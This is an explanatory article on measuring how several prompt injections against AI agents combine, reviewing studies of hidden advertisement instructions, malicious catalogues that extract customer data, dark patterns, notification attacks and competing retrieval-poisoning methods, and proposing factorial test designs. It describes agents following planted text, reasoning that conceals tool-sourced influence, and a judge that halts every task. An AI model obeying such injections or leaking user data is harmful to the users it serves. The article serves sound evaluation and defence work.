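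Most injections reach an agent through its tools, and the agent's written reasoning may reveal less about the influence of text that arrives that way. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's response. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to say in its reasoning that it had decided to follow it if the text had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

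Gema and colleagues also told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, then measured how often the models followed a preference without recording the decision. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool responses and user messages for seven models but widened it for four. The study used preferences rather than attacks and didn't test whether the written reasoning caused the answers. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't rule out the pop-up as a cause because the agent's reasoning mentions only the recall notice.

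The evaluator could instead ask the agent whether it would have acted differently without the notice. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer such questions about their own responses. Training made the models more accurate, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

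The researchers obtained the correct answers by changing the prompt and sampling new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two parameters in the code, it made the mistake in only one of 30. This is direct evidence that the names contributed to the error, regardless of any explanation the model might have given.

### Removing one injection and running again

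An evaluator can do the same with the kettle by removing the notice and keeping the pop-up. If the wrong orders stop, the notice was necessary in that shop. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this *leave-one-out* method in a defence against injections, because it directly measures how removing a piece of text affects the model's output. In World 1, removing the notice reduces the error rate from 60% to zero, while removing the pop-up changes nothing, so the method correctly identifies the notice as the cause.

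Removing one injection at a time fails to reveal the cause when either injection would have been enough. Suppose a notice and a pop-up each have an attack success rate of 60% alone, and the pair also has a rate of 60%. Removing either one leaves the rate unchanged, so an evaluator who takes an unchanged rate as proof that the removed injection is harmless would wrongly dismiss both.

Wang and colleagues measured this problem while developing TracLLM, a method for finding the text responsible for a model's output. They inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents and tried to recover the affected passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out) found only 13% to 18% of them across three datasets, while giving the model one passage at a time found 77% to 83%. The five copies count as a single injection, but the results were similar when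 the researchers planted five malicious texts in a database, each generally sufficient to produce the wrong answer. Leave-one-out found 24% to 34% of those texts, and testing each text alone found 76% to 87%.

Removing many different combinations of passages does better. *ContextCite* (2024), which uses this approach, ranked the prompt injection as the most influential source more than 95% of the time in its own tests. Wang and colleagues found that it recovered 60% to 70% of the malicious passages when tested against the five copies. The figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of the extra copies alone.

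With exactly two injections, removing one makes the rerun a single-injection run. An evaluator who removes each in turn and also has clean runs can recognise that either injection was enough, because the error rate is 60% with the notice alone, 60% with the pop-up alone and zero with neither. With five injections, removing one leaves four, so the rerun doesn't show what any of them does alone. The evaluator would have to test other combinations too.

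Leave-one-out can also assign too much blame. In World 4, removing the notice lowers the error rate by 60 percentage points, and so does removing the pop-up. These effects add up to 120 points, although the agent goes wrong in only 60% of runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem when finding which step of a run caused a failure. If the failure requires two bad steps together, testing one step at a time can assign full blame to both or none to either, depending on what happens to the other step during the test.

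Shah divides the blame with the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each cause contributes over every order in which the causes could be added. In World 4, the notice contributes nothing if it comes before the pop-up and 60 points if it comes after, so its share is 30 points, and so is the pop-up's. In simulated cases with known answers, Shah's estimates came close to the correct shares.

But a developer can't tell from an equal split what to fix. If either injection is enough on its own, the notice adds 60 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each share is again 30 points. Here the developer would have to block both injections, whereas in World 4 blocking either one solves the problem.

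To explain one particular run, an evaluator must also rerun it with everything except the injection unchanged, including the random events. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with copies of an environment saved at 24 points, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The copies appeared identical to the originals, but when tools failed at random 5% of the time, runs from nine of the 24 copies diverged from the original. At a failure rate of 20%, 20 diverged. The copies did not include the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched.

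Evaluators may be unable to control this randomness when the model runs on a provider's servers. They can still measure the notice's overall effect by comparing rates over repeated runs, but this may not show why the agent went wrong in a particular run.

### Giving each injection its own goal

The evaluator could also give the two injections different attacker goals. The recall notice could still promote the partner's kettle, while the pop-up could promote an extended warranty. If the agent then buys the right kettle with the warranty, the evaluator can tell from the order that the agent met the pop-up's goal and not the notice's.

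The notice may still have contributed to the warranty purchase. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the agent buys the warranty in 10% of runs with the pop-up alone, in 40% of runs with both injections, and never with the notice alone or in clean runs. The recall notice might make the agent worry about faulty kettles, so a warranty seems sensible. An evaluator who counts successes only by goal will credit the pop-up with the full 40%, although 30 of those percentage points also depend on the notice.

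Giving each attack a separate goal supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose the pop-up asks the agent to enter a randomly generated code that appears nowhere else in the shop, and the agent enters it. The agent must have read the code in the pop-up, so the pop-up was necessary for this action. But the agent may have trusted the pop-up only because of the notice. To find out, the evaluator has to test the pop-up without the notice.

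## What happens to success rates when attacks are present together?

Few published studies test the same attacks both alone and together. Most of those that do used 2024 models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent goes wrong. They are more useful for comparing the success rate of two attacks together with the rate of each alone.

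### What to expect if the attacks do not interact

Suppose the recall notice alone has an ASR of 40% and the pop-up alone has an ASR of 50% (both figures are invented). If the two don't interact, the agent goes wrong with both present exactly when at least one would have worked alone. The combined rate then depends on how much the two sets of runs overlap. It is 50% if the pop-up works in every run where the notice does, and 90% if the two never work in the same run.

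More generally, let p and q be the success rates of the two attacks when each is used alone. If the attacks don't interact, the combined rate is at least the larger of p and q and at most p + q (or 100%, if the sum exceeds that). This upper limit is the *no-interaction ceiling*. A combined rate above it means that in some runs the agent went wrong only because both attacks were present. A combined rate below the lower limit means that one attack sometimes prevented the other from succeeding.

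The *independent prediction*, which assumes the two attacks' outcomes are unrelated, lies between these limits. If the agent resists the notice in 60% of runs and the pop-up in 50%, it is predicted to resist both in 30% of runs and go wrong in the other 70%. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the attacks' separate success rates.

A combined rate can differ from this prediction even if the attacks don't interact, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. For example, on half the tasks the notice might work 80% of the time and the pop-up every time, while on the other half neither ever works. The separate rates would still be 40% and 50%, but the combined rate would be 50%, 20 points below the prediction.

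The compound attacks in *Beyond Instruction Override* suggest that this kind of overlap is common. Zhang and colleagues kept a single-reason attack only if its reason was enough by itself to justify the harmful action. With no defence, the compound attacks reached an ASR of only 21.8%. Even the two weakest kinds of reason would have reached 24.4% together if they had worked independently, so the reasons probably misled the agents in many of the same cases. However, each compound attack was a single payload, so this is only indirect evidence about separate injections.

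### Two advertisements on one page

The clearest comparison comes from Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, a framework for adding attacks to existing tests of agents. They used two sites from WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites: a forum modelled on Reddit, with 114 tasks, and an online shop, with 192. In their scenario, an attacker buys space for two advertisements, a banner with instructions hidden in the text description of its image and a pop-up window with hidden instructions. People can't see the instructions, but the agents read a text version of each page that includes them.

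The table gives the ASR with no defence. The prediction and the ceiling follow from the two separate rates.

| Site and model | Banner alone | Pop-up alone | Independent prediction | Ceiling | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, GPT-4o | 80.7% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Forum, GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 94.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Forum, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 96.4% |
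| Shop, GPT-4o | 35.4% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Shop, GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.6% | 42.7% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 97.4% |

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that combining attacks amplifies the vulnerability. Four of the six combined rates are within about three points of the rate expected if the attacks worked independently, so they are not evidence that either advertisement made the other more effective. The forum results could hardly have shown such an effect, because the pop-up alone succeeded in 88.5% to 97.4% of runs. GPT-4o mini's combined rate in the shop is eight points above the independent prediction but below the maximum possible without an interaction, so an interaction isn't needed to explain it either.

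Claude 3.5 Sonnet's combined rate in the shop was 97.4%, which exceeds the ceiling by 14 points, so in at least 14% of runs the agent went wrong only because both advertisements were present. If the three rates are independent estimates, this excess is about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The combined rate also exceeded the ceiling in a second set of runs with Llama Guard, a safety filter that did almost nothing to protect this agent. The banner alone succeeded in 36.5% of runs, the pop-up alone in 42.7% and the two together in 95.8%, compared with a ceiling of 79.2%.

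The combination also changed which model looked safer. In the shop, pop-ups alone succeeded in 92.7% of runs against GPT-4o and 42.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With both the pop-ups and the banner present, the rates were 92.2% for GPT-4o and 97.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the banner made almost no difference for GPT-4o, whose rate fell by the equivalent of one task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the shop tasks in clean runs and 17.2% with the banner, but none with the pop-up, even in the 57.3% of pop-up runs where the attack failed. The pop-up may have left the agent stuck on the page, and a stuck agent might be more willing to follow a banner that seems to offer a way forward. Or the advertisements may have made each other more believable, since both contain instructions to report somewhere before continuing with the task. Boisvert and colleagues don't test either explanation.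 Pairing the banner with a pop-up that contains no instructions would help, because an attack success rate near 97% would suggest that the obstruction was enough.

The paper's example check counts a web attack as successful when the agent reaches any address on a list of the attacker's addresses. A success in a combined run therefore shows that the agent followed at least one advertisement, but not which one. The published banner and pop-up send the agent to different addresses, so a log of the pages it visited could have shown which ones it followed, but the paper reports only the total.

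Llama Guard also produced the opposite result. With the filter on, the pop-up alone succeeded against GPT-4o in 92.1% of the shop runs, but the pop-up and banner advertisements together succeeded in only 69.3%. That is 23 points below the lower limit, so the banner must have protected the agent in some runs. The filter ends a run when it flags a message, so the banner may have triggered it before the agent could follow the pop-up. This explanation is incomplete, because the same filter barely lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's combined rate with the same advertisements.

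Boisvert and colleagues also tested a stricter defence, in which GPT-4o read each conversation and stopped the run if it detected an attack. This reduced every ASR on both sites to zero, for both single and combined attacks. It also reduced task success under attack to zero, because an agent that stops whenever it encounters a malicious advertisement can't finish any task on a site that carries one.

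As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of this comparison with newer models, so the largest documented interaction between two injections comes from one 2024 model tested in one simulated shop.

### A malicious customer and a malicious catalogue

Boisvert and colleagues also combined two attacks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. In one, the customer pressures the agent to give compensation or a refund that it shouldn't. This isn't an injection in the sense used here, because the attacker is the agent's own user. In the other attack, a product catalogue that the agent consults contains instructions meant to extract the customer's name and postcode.

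The table shows the ASR without the GPT-4o judge and then with it.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer alone (airline tasks) | 29.3%, then 22.7% | 11.0%, then 8.0% | 2.7%, then 0.7% |
| Malicious catalogue alone (retail tasks) | 34.8%, then 8.7% | 17.4%, then 2.0% | 39.1%, then 11.3% |
| Both (retail tasks) | 70.8%, then 28.2% | 69.2%, then 21.9% | 39.5%, then 20.6% |

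These figures come from the paper's full results. A shorter table in the main text gives lower defended rates for GPT-4o, but those rates match GPT-4o mini's, so they are probably a copying error.

GPT-4o mini's combined success rate is 69.2%, and its separate rates add up to 28.4%. This large gap may not come from an interaction between the attacks, because the customer attack ran alone only on 50 airline tasks, while the combined attack ran on retail tasks. The airline rate can't replace the missing retail rate, since a customer who fails to get a free upgrade from an airline might still get a refund from a shop.

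The combined figures also exclude any trial in which the conditions for triggering both attacks weren't met. If GPT-4o encountered the malicious catalogue in only half of the catalogue-only runs, an overall rate of 34.8% would correspond to 69.6% of the runs with exposure, which is almost the combined rate without any contribution from the customer. The paper doesn't report how many trials it excluded, but it does give a clean task-success rate for each condition. GPT-4o's was 51.3% for the catalogue attack and 43.4% for the combined one, so the two rows probably describe different mixes of tasks.

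The two attacks have different goals, so Boisvert and colleagues could see which one succeeded. They sorted GPT-4o's combined runs by what the customer had asked for. Both attacks succeeded together more often when the customer wanted to cancel an order, and both failed more often when the customer wanted to return a product. The refund attack rarely succeeded without the data leak. The researchers suggest that the attacks may help each other in cancellations and interfere with each other in returns, and that the refund attack relies on the leak. But some requests may make both attacks easier, which would produce the same pattern. Retail runs with only the malicious customer would show how often the refund attack succeeds on its own.

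The judge stopped a smaller share of the combined attacks than of the catalogue attacks. It cut GPT-4o's attack success rate by 75% when only the catalogue was malicious and by 60% when the customer was malicious too. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cuts were 71% and 48%. A simple explanation is that the judge was bad at detecting malicious customers, at least for GPT-4o, where it lowered the airline rate only from 29.3% to 22.7%. Any test that adds such customers would then show a weaker defence, even if two attacks together are no harder to detect.

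### Several dark patterns on one site

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies more than two attacks. It introduces TrickyArena, four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that an evaluator can switch on or off. In one scenario, the user asks for the best-reviewed water bottle while the shop adds a warranty to the cart and displays a cookie notice that makes it hard to refuse cookies. Each pattern has its own goal, so a program can check the log for each one separately.

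The researchers first tested six web agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 scenarios with exactly one pattern, running each scenario three times per agent. The agents fell for the pattern 41.1% of the time on average, ranging from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern. The researchers then tested 57 scenarios with two patterns, 18 with three and 4 with four.

As the number of patterns rose, the agents completed fewer tasks and became more likely to fall for at least one pattern. The second result can occur even if the patterns do not affect one another. An agent with an independent 41.1% chance of falling for each pattern would fall for at least one of two patterns in 65% of runs, and at least one of four in 88%.

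Ersoy and colleagues also compared how often an agent fell for the same pattern, on the same site and task, when it appeared alone and when it appeared with others. They report the average relative change. Relative change is undefined for a pattern that never worked alone, so they smoothed the rates with a value of 0.5%. If they added this value to both rates, a pattern that worked in none of three runs alone and one of three with others would show an increase of about 6,700%. A pattern with the opposite results would show a decrease of about 99%. These two changes cancel out in the raw counts, but their average is an increase of nearly 3,300%. Ersoy and colleagues note that the method makes some changes look especially large. An average calculated this way is poor evidence that patterns strengthen one another.

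Ersoy and colleagues claim that some patterns worked on certain agents only when combined with other patterns. Four of the six agents fell for at least one pattern in a combination after resisting it in every run where it appeared alone. The researchers inspected the recordings of two such cases, about a tenth of the total.

In the first case, Skyvern was using the health portal. It avoided a pop-up that tries to make users feel guilty for declining an offer when that pop-up appeared alone. When the site also showed a second pop-up and a dialogue box that blocked the page, Skyvern interacted with all three and fell for each. The guilt-inducing pop-up was the first one in the foreground. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that Skyvern pays more attention to obstacles when there are several.

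In the second case, another web agent, BrowserUse, had to find the first sentence of a news article. The page carried a large advertisement asking for political donations. BrowserUse ignored the advertisement when it was the only dark pattern. When three dialogue boxes were also in the way, BrowserUse clicked the button to donate.

BrowserUse worked from the page's code, without screenshots, so it could press buttons behind an open dialogue box. It opened several boxes at once, with no obvious plan, and pressed other elements on the page, including the donation button. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that BrowserUse may have shortened the code and lost the information that a box was open, or that the additional code may have distracted it from the task. In either case, the dialogue boxes seem to have confused the agent, which made the advertisement more effective.

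Both explanations are plausible, but three runs are too few to establish that a pattern doesn't work alone. A pattern that succeeds 20% of the time will fail in all three runs 51% of the time (0.8³). Even if combining it with other patterns changes nothing, it will succeed at least once in three combined runs 49% of the time. About one in four such patterns would therefore appear to work only in combination. Ersoy and colleagues found around 20 cases across six agents and dozens of scenarios, and chance could plausibly account for many of them. They could check by rerunning those cases with the pattern alone, for example 30 times each. A pattern with a 20% success rate would fail all 30 runs only about 0.1% of the time, so 30 failures would make that rate very unlikely.

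Combinations can also make a pattern look weaker. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 runs in which the weaker agents had failed the task without falling for the pattern, and found that most hadn't deliberately avoided it. Some had stalled at an obstacle, and others had failed before they reached the pattern, for instance by never reaching the checkout where the unwanted warranty would have cost money. So a pop-up that stops an agent early can lower the measured success of every later pattern.

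### When either attack counts as a success

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, tested phone agents with two attacks that arrive as notifications. The first uses the notification's text to mislead the agent into treating its task as already finished. The second relies on timing. The models took about 3 to 12 seconds on average to choose an action, and the agent didn't detect changes on the screen during that time. If a notification appears in this interval and covers the button the agent was going to press, the agent may press the notification instead.

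The researchers ran each attack alone and then both together. They tested three agents on 61 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and a fourth agent, AppAgent, on 45 tasks in popular apps. Each of the four agents ran on five models, including GPT-4o, for a total of 20 agent-model pairings. The table shows five of these pairings, with the range of success rates that would be possible for the combined attacks if they did not interact.

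| Agent and model | Text alone | Timing alone | Range without interaction | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, GPT-4o | 59% | 25% | 59% to 84% | 72% |
| M3A, GLM-4V-Plus | 81% | 16% | 81% to 97% | 93% |
| I3A, GLM-4V-Plus | 75% | 13% | 75% to 88% | 51% |
| T3A, GLM-4V-Plus | 11% | 16% | 16% to 27% | 59% |
| AppAgent, Qwen2-VL-7B | 51% | 11% | 51% to 62% | 84% |

The combined rate is within the range for eight of the 20 pairings, below it for six and above it for six. The measure of success makes it unsafe to conclude from these counts that interactions are common and can go in either direction.

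Chen, Hu and colleagues count the text attack as successful if the agent takes fewer steps than it did in the clean run. This fits an attack designed to make the agent stop early. But the number of steps can also vary between clean runs, so the text attack could have a success rate well above zero even if no agent read the notification. The study doesn't compare clean runs with each other, which would show this background rate. Also, in at least two of the twelve pairings outside the range, the difference is only one task.

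The combined ASR counts a run if the agent finished in fewer steps, pressed the notification by mistake, or did both. Mistaken presses appear in the log, so the study could have reported the two outcomes separately. The combined ASR shows how often at least one of them occurred, but not whether the timing attack made the text more persuasive.

Task success avoids the problem with step counts. M3A with GPT-4o completed 61% of its tasks in clean runs, 39% with the text attack, 34% with the timing attack and 20% with both. The text attack left about 64% of the original successes and the timing attack about 56%. If the two worked independently, 22% of the tasks would succeed with both, close to the observed 20%. With the agent I3A, GPT-4o's task success fell from 54% to 34% with the text attack, 31% with the timing attack and 29% with both. The same calculation gives 20% for both, so the second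 attack did less damage than expected.

Even the task success rate can overstate what an agent did. Some AndroidWorld tasks ask for a setting that the phone already has, such as Wi-Fi being on, so an agent that stops immediately still gets credit. With both attacks present, M3A with GLM-4V-Plus had a success rate of 11%, which fell to 2% when the researchers removed these cases.

Agent Security Bench pools its results in a similar way. Its mixed attack puts instructions in the user's prompt, a tool's output and the agent's memory, all meant to make the agent call the same tool. Averaged over 13 models, the mixed attack succeeded about 84% of the time. The separate rates were about 73% for the prompt, 28% for the tool output and 8% for memory. If the three attacks worked independently, at least one would succeed about 82% of the time, so the success rate of the mixed attack, the benchmark's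 highest, can be explained without any interaction between them. Most of that success probably comes from the prompt, which an outsider who can only write web pages or emails doesn't control.

Attacks that arrive at different times can also be present together in an agent's memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents with one attack, then a different one later in the same session. Both could succeed, but the results depended on the model and the order of the attacks. When the theft of login details came first and the promotion of a brand second, the ASR of the theft against Haiku was 30%, compared with 60% otherwise. Opus was the hardest model to attack, with an average ASR of 18.3%, but the attacks persisted in its memory at an average rate of 93.3%, the highest of any model. They could still succeed against a weaker model that later uses the same memory.

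### Attackers who want different things

The experiments described so far test whether an agent is worse off with more attacks. An attacker with rivals also cares whether its own attack succeeds against theirs. Suppose one seller plants text that promotes the partner's kettle and another plants text that promotes a third brand. The agent buys only one kettle, so each seller's ASR can fall even if the agent is as easy to mislead as before.

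Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of rivalry in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents for the ones most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker can *poison* the collection by adding documents that support a false answer. Unlike agents, which take actions, these systems only answer questions, but they process outside text in a similar way.

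The researchers compared seven published attack methods on 100 factual questions, mainly with the model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. For each question, GPT-4o wrote eight false answers, and the researchers checked that the answers were about equally believable. Every attacker added five documents, and the system retrieved five in total. In each round, the software picked a question and two or more attackers at random, and each attacker tried to get a different false answer accepted. Some false answers might still be easier to promote than others, so the software repeated the round with every possible assignment of answers to attackers, which meant six versions for three attackers. If the system's answer named two of the false answers as possibilities, both attackers won.

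Chen, Yang and colleagues measured competitive strength with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests. Each attacker i has a number θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). The software raises the winners' numbers and lowers the losers' after each round until the ranking stops changing. The method GASLITE ended with 1.69, and the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which uses the inner workings of the search component, ended with 0.11. These values imply that GASLITE would win about 83% of contests between the two.

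The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of five of the methods, each alone and with competing attacks present. For the last two columns, the researchers tested the attacks on different wordings of a question from the ones the attackers had prepared for.

| Method | Alone | Among rivals | Alone, reworded | Among rivals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 81.3% | 49.5% |
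| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 12.3% | 87.4% | 7.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 7.6% | 72.9% | 12.4% |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 41.5% | 7.7% |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 0.1% |

On the original questions, the same method had the highest success rate both alone and in competition with other attacks. AdvDecoding, however, overtook black-box PoisonedRAG in competition, despite a much lower success rate alone. On the reworded questions, white-box PoisonedRAG ranked first alone but fourth in competition, behind the simpler black-box version of the same method.

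Most of this reordering probably happens during the search, before the language model reads anything. The system retrieves only five documents, so five from one attacker can keep out all the others. White-box PoisonedRAG's retrieval score was 0.98 alone (1 is the maximum) and 0.18 among rivals, while GASLITE's stayed above 0.99. In a separate test, the researchers put each method's best document straight into the search results, so it didn't have to compete for a place. GASLITE's document succeeded 74.2% of the time and white-box PoisonedRAG's 72.8%. The two are therefore about equally effective once the model reads them, and the large gap between them among rivals comes mainly from how often their documents are retrieved.

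A single number for competitive strength also leaves out some of the results. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that CorpusPoison, another of the seven methods, outperformed AdvDecoding and both versions of PoisonedRAG in contests between two attackers. In the random competition, which could include more attackers, its θ was lower than all three. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one fixed strength, so it can't describe an attack that does well against one rival but badly against several at once.

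ContentPoison's success also depended on timing. When it and CorpusPoison added their documents at the same time, ContentPoison succeeded in 10% of cases. It never succeeded when it went first. When it went second, with access to CorpusPoison's documents, it succeeded in 40% of cases, slightly more often than when used alone. The researchers tested ContentPoison on only 20 questions because it needs so much computing time, so the exact rates are uncertain. GASLITE won regardless of order.

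## Can several attacks be tested together without losing attribution?

Every round of the competition between poisoning methods contained at least two attacks, yet the researchers could still rank the methods because their software kept changing which attackers took part. An evaluator of agents can do something similar by switching each injection on and off independently across runs. Each injection is then present in some runs and absent from comparable ones, so the evaluator can measure its effect even when most runs contain several attacks. The evaluator can't separate the injections' effects if every attacked run contains the same bundle.

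Statisticians call the problem with a fixed bundle *confounding*. Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025) gives the example of four runs of a chemical process, two at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200° with 1.5%. A few runs at 250° with 1.5% catalyst would begin to separate the two effects.

Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of changes they tested together by running more tests afterwards. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, a pilot found no effect, so the researchers added information to the memory's index and made two changes to the prompt, all together. They later ran the combinations of the three changes and could then attribute the improvement to the index, which raised the score by 0.198, to about 0.73. The two prompt changes had estimated effects of +0.013 and −0.019, neither distinguishable from zero.

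### All four combinations of two injections

A *factorial design* runs every on/off combination of several injections, or a planned subset of them. With the recall notice (A) and the pop-up (B), there are four combinations. Suppose the agent orders the partner's kettle at these invented rates:

| | No pop-up | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| No recall notice | 0% | 30% |
| Recall notice | 20% | 60% |

The notice raises the rate by 20 points without the pop-up and by 30 points with it. Its *average effect* is the mean, 25 points. The pop-up adds 30 points without the notice and 40 with it, so its average effect is 35 points. The *interaction* is the amount by which the pop-up changes the notice's effect, 30 − 20 = 10 points. The notice changes the pop-up's effect by the same amount, 40 − 30 = 10 points. Some textbooks halve this number, so an evaluator should state the formula used.

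An attack's average effect can differ from its effect alone. The notice adds 20 points when it is the only attack and 30 when the pop-up is also present, so its average effect is 25 points if half the runs contain the pop-up. If only a tenth did, the average would be 21 points (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30). The difference can be much larger. When neither injection works alone but the two together succeed in 60% of runs, each has an average effect of 30 points. Publishing the success rates for all four combinations avoids this confusion.

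The size of an interaction, and even its sign, depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a clumsier agent orders the partner's kettle in 10% of clean runs, 30% of runs with only the notice, 50% with only the pop-up and 75% with both. In percentage points, the notice adds 20 alone and 25 alongside the pop-up, so the interaction is positive. Many statistical models instead use odds, the ratio of wrong orders to all other outcomes. The notice multiplies the odds by about 3.9 alone (from 1:9 to 3:7) but only by 3 alongside the pop-up (from 1:1 to 3:1), so the interaction is negative. Percentage points are the better scale for a developer who wants to know how many orders will go wrong.

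### Four manipulative styles in sixteen combinations

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, ran a full factorial experiment on six language models. They used about 30,000 multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer. They varied four manipulative styles in the user's message: an order to obey, an insult, a promise of future approval, and a demand to accept the user's description of reality. A message could contain any combination of the four, or none. The system prompt told the model either to put truth first or to please the user, which made 32 conditions in total. The manipulation came from the user, not from planted content, but an evaluator could vary injections in the same way.

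Averaged over the other conditions, the order to obey multiplied GPT-5's odds of giving in by about 6.7 but nearly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A test that always used all four styles together would not have shown these opposite effects.

An average can also hide opposite effects within one model. The demand to accept the user's reality had an average effect close to zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the coefficients that An and colleagues report imply that it multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the truthful system prompt and by about 0.4 under the pleasing one. The researchers could see this because their statistical model included interactions between the system prompt and each style. It did not include interactions between two styles, so the published results don't show whether an insult makes an order more effective, although the researchers collected the data needed to test this.

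### How precise each design is

Suppose an evaluator has four attacks and 1,000 runs. A single-injection design divides the runs into five groups of 200, one clean and one for each attack. The standard error of an attack's estimated effect is largest when the rates in the clean and attack groups are both 50%, where it is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5.0 percentage points.

A full factorial design has 16 combinations, with 62 or 63 runs each. Each attack is present in about 500 runs and absent from about 500, so every run contributes to all four comparisons. The standard error of each attack's average effect is at most √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. The single-injection design would need 2,500 runs to match this. With 1,000 runs, giving a third of them to the clean group, which all four comparisons share, would reduce the single-injection design's standard error only from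 5.0 to 4.7 points.

Interactions are harder to measure. With 1,000 runs, each of the four combinations of A and B appears about 250 times, and the standard error of their interaction can reach 6.3 points, so an interaction of 10 points could be hard to distinguish from none. Five single-injection groups can't measure the interaction at all, because A and B never appear in the same run.

The factorial's advantage can disappear when attacks rarely work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Suppose each of the four attacks succeeds 5% of the time alone, they work independently, and clean runs never fail. The standard error is then about 1.5 points in the single-injection design and 1.8 in the factorial. In the factorial,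 other attacks still cause failures in the runs without A, which adds noise. A's average effect is also slightly smaller, because another attack would sometimes have caused the failure anyway. Under these assumptions, the standard errors are about equal when each attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the factorial is more precise above that.

### The cost of more attacks

Each added attack doubles the number of combinations, so ten attacks have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million. An evaluator who only wants each attack's average effect doesn't need to run every combination. For each run, they can decide at random whether to include each attack.

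However, if each of ten injections has a 50% chance of appearing, a run contains five on average, and only about one run in a thousand contains none. The average effects then describe an environment crowded with attacks. With a 10% chance each, about 35% of runs contain no injections, 39% contain one and 26% contain more. This is closer to a shop with occasional attacks, but each injection appears in only about 100 of 1,000 runs, so the estimate of its effect is less certain.

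The evaluator can also fix the number of injections per run. *TCARD* (2026) used such a design to test 15 optional parts of a prompt, such as a role or a request to check the answer. Every prompt contained exactly three of these parts, which gives 455 possible prompts, and each design used 21 of them. *TCARD* ran every prompt on the same 200 mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B.

An evaluator could build scenes with exactly three injections in the same way, but would need to add clean runs. When every scene contains three injections, adding one always means removing another. Without clean runs, the results can show that the recall notice is more effective than the pop-up, but not how much effect either has compared with a shop with no attacks.

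### What a smaller set of combinations leaves out

A *fractional factorial design* tests only a planned subset of the possible combinations. Suppose the evaluator adds a third injection, a fake customer review (C). The recall notice is now harmless in every combination, and the agent goes wrong only when it sees both the pop-up and the review. The table divides the eight combinations into two halves.

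| First half | Wrong orders | Second half | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | None | 0% |
| B | 0% | A and B | 0% |
| C | 0% | A and C | 0% |
| A, B and C | 60% | B and C | 60% |

An evaluator who runs only the first half compares the two combinations that contain A with the two that don't. The average is 30% with A and 0% without it, so A, the harmless notice, appears to add 30 percentage points. In these four combinations, the estimate for A always includes the interaction between B and C. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. *What's Behind Aliasing in Fractional-Factorial Designs*, from the software company Stat-Ease, works through an example in which a factor with an effect of −1 appears to have an effect of −22.5, because the estimate also includes an interaction of −21.5.

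In the second half, the notice appears to have an effect of −30 points, and averaging the two halves gives the correct answer, zero. An evaluator can therefore start with one half and run the other if the result matters. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends this as one way to separate two-factor interactions after a half-fraction of four factors, where eight more combinations complete the set of sixteen.

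Larger fractions can avoid most of the problem. *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) gives designs that keep every average effect and every two-factor interaction separate, assuming that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Under that assumption, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to test five injections. Whether the assumption is safe depends on the attacks, since an attacker who splits one instruction across three emails deliberately creates an interaction among three factors.

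### Evidence from software failures

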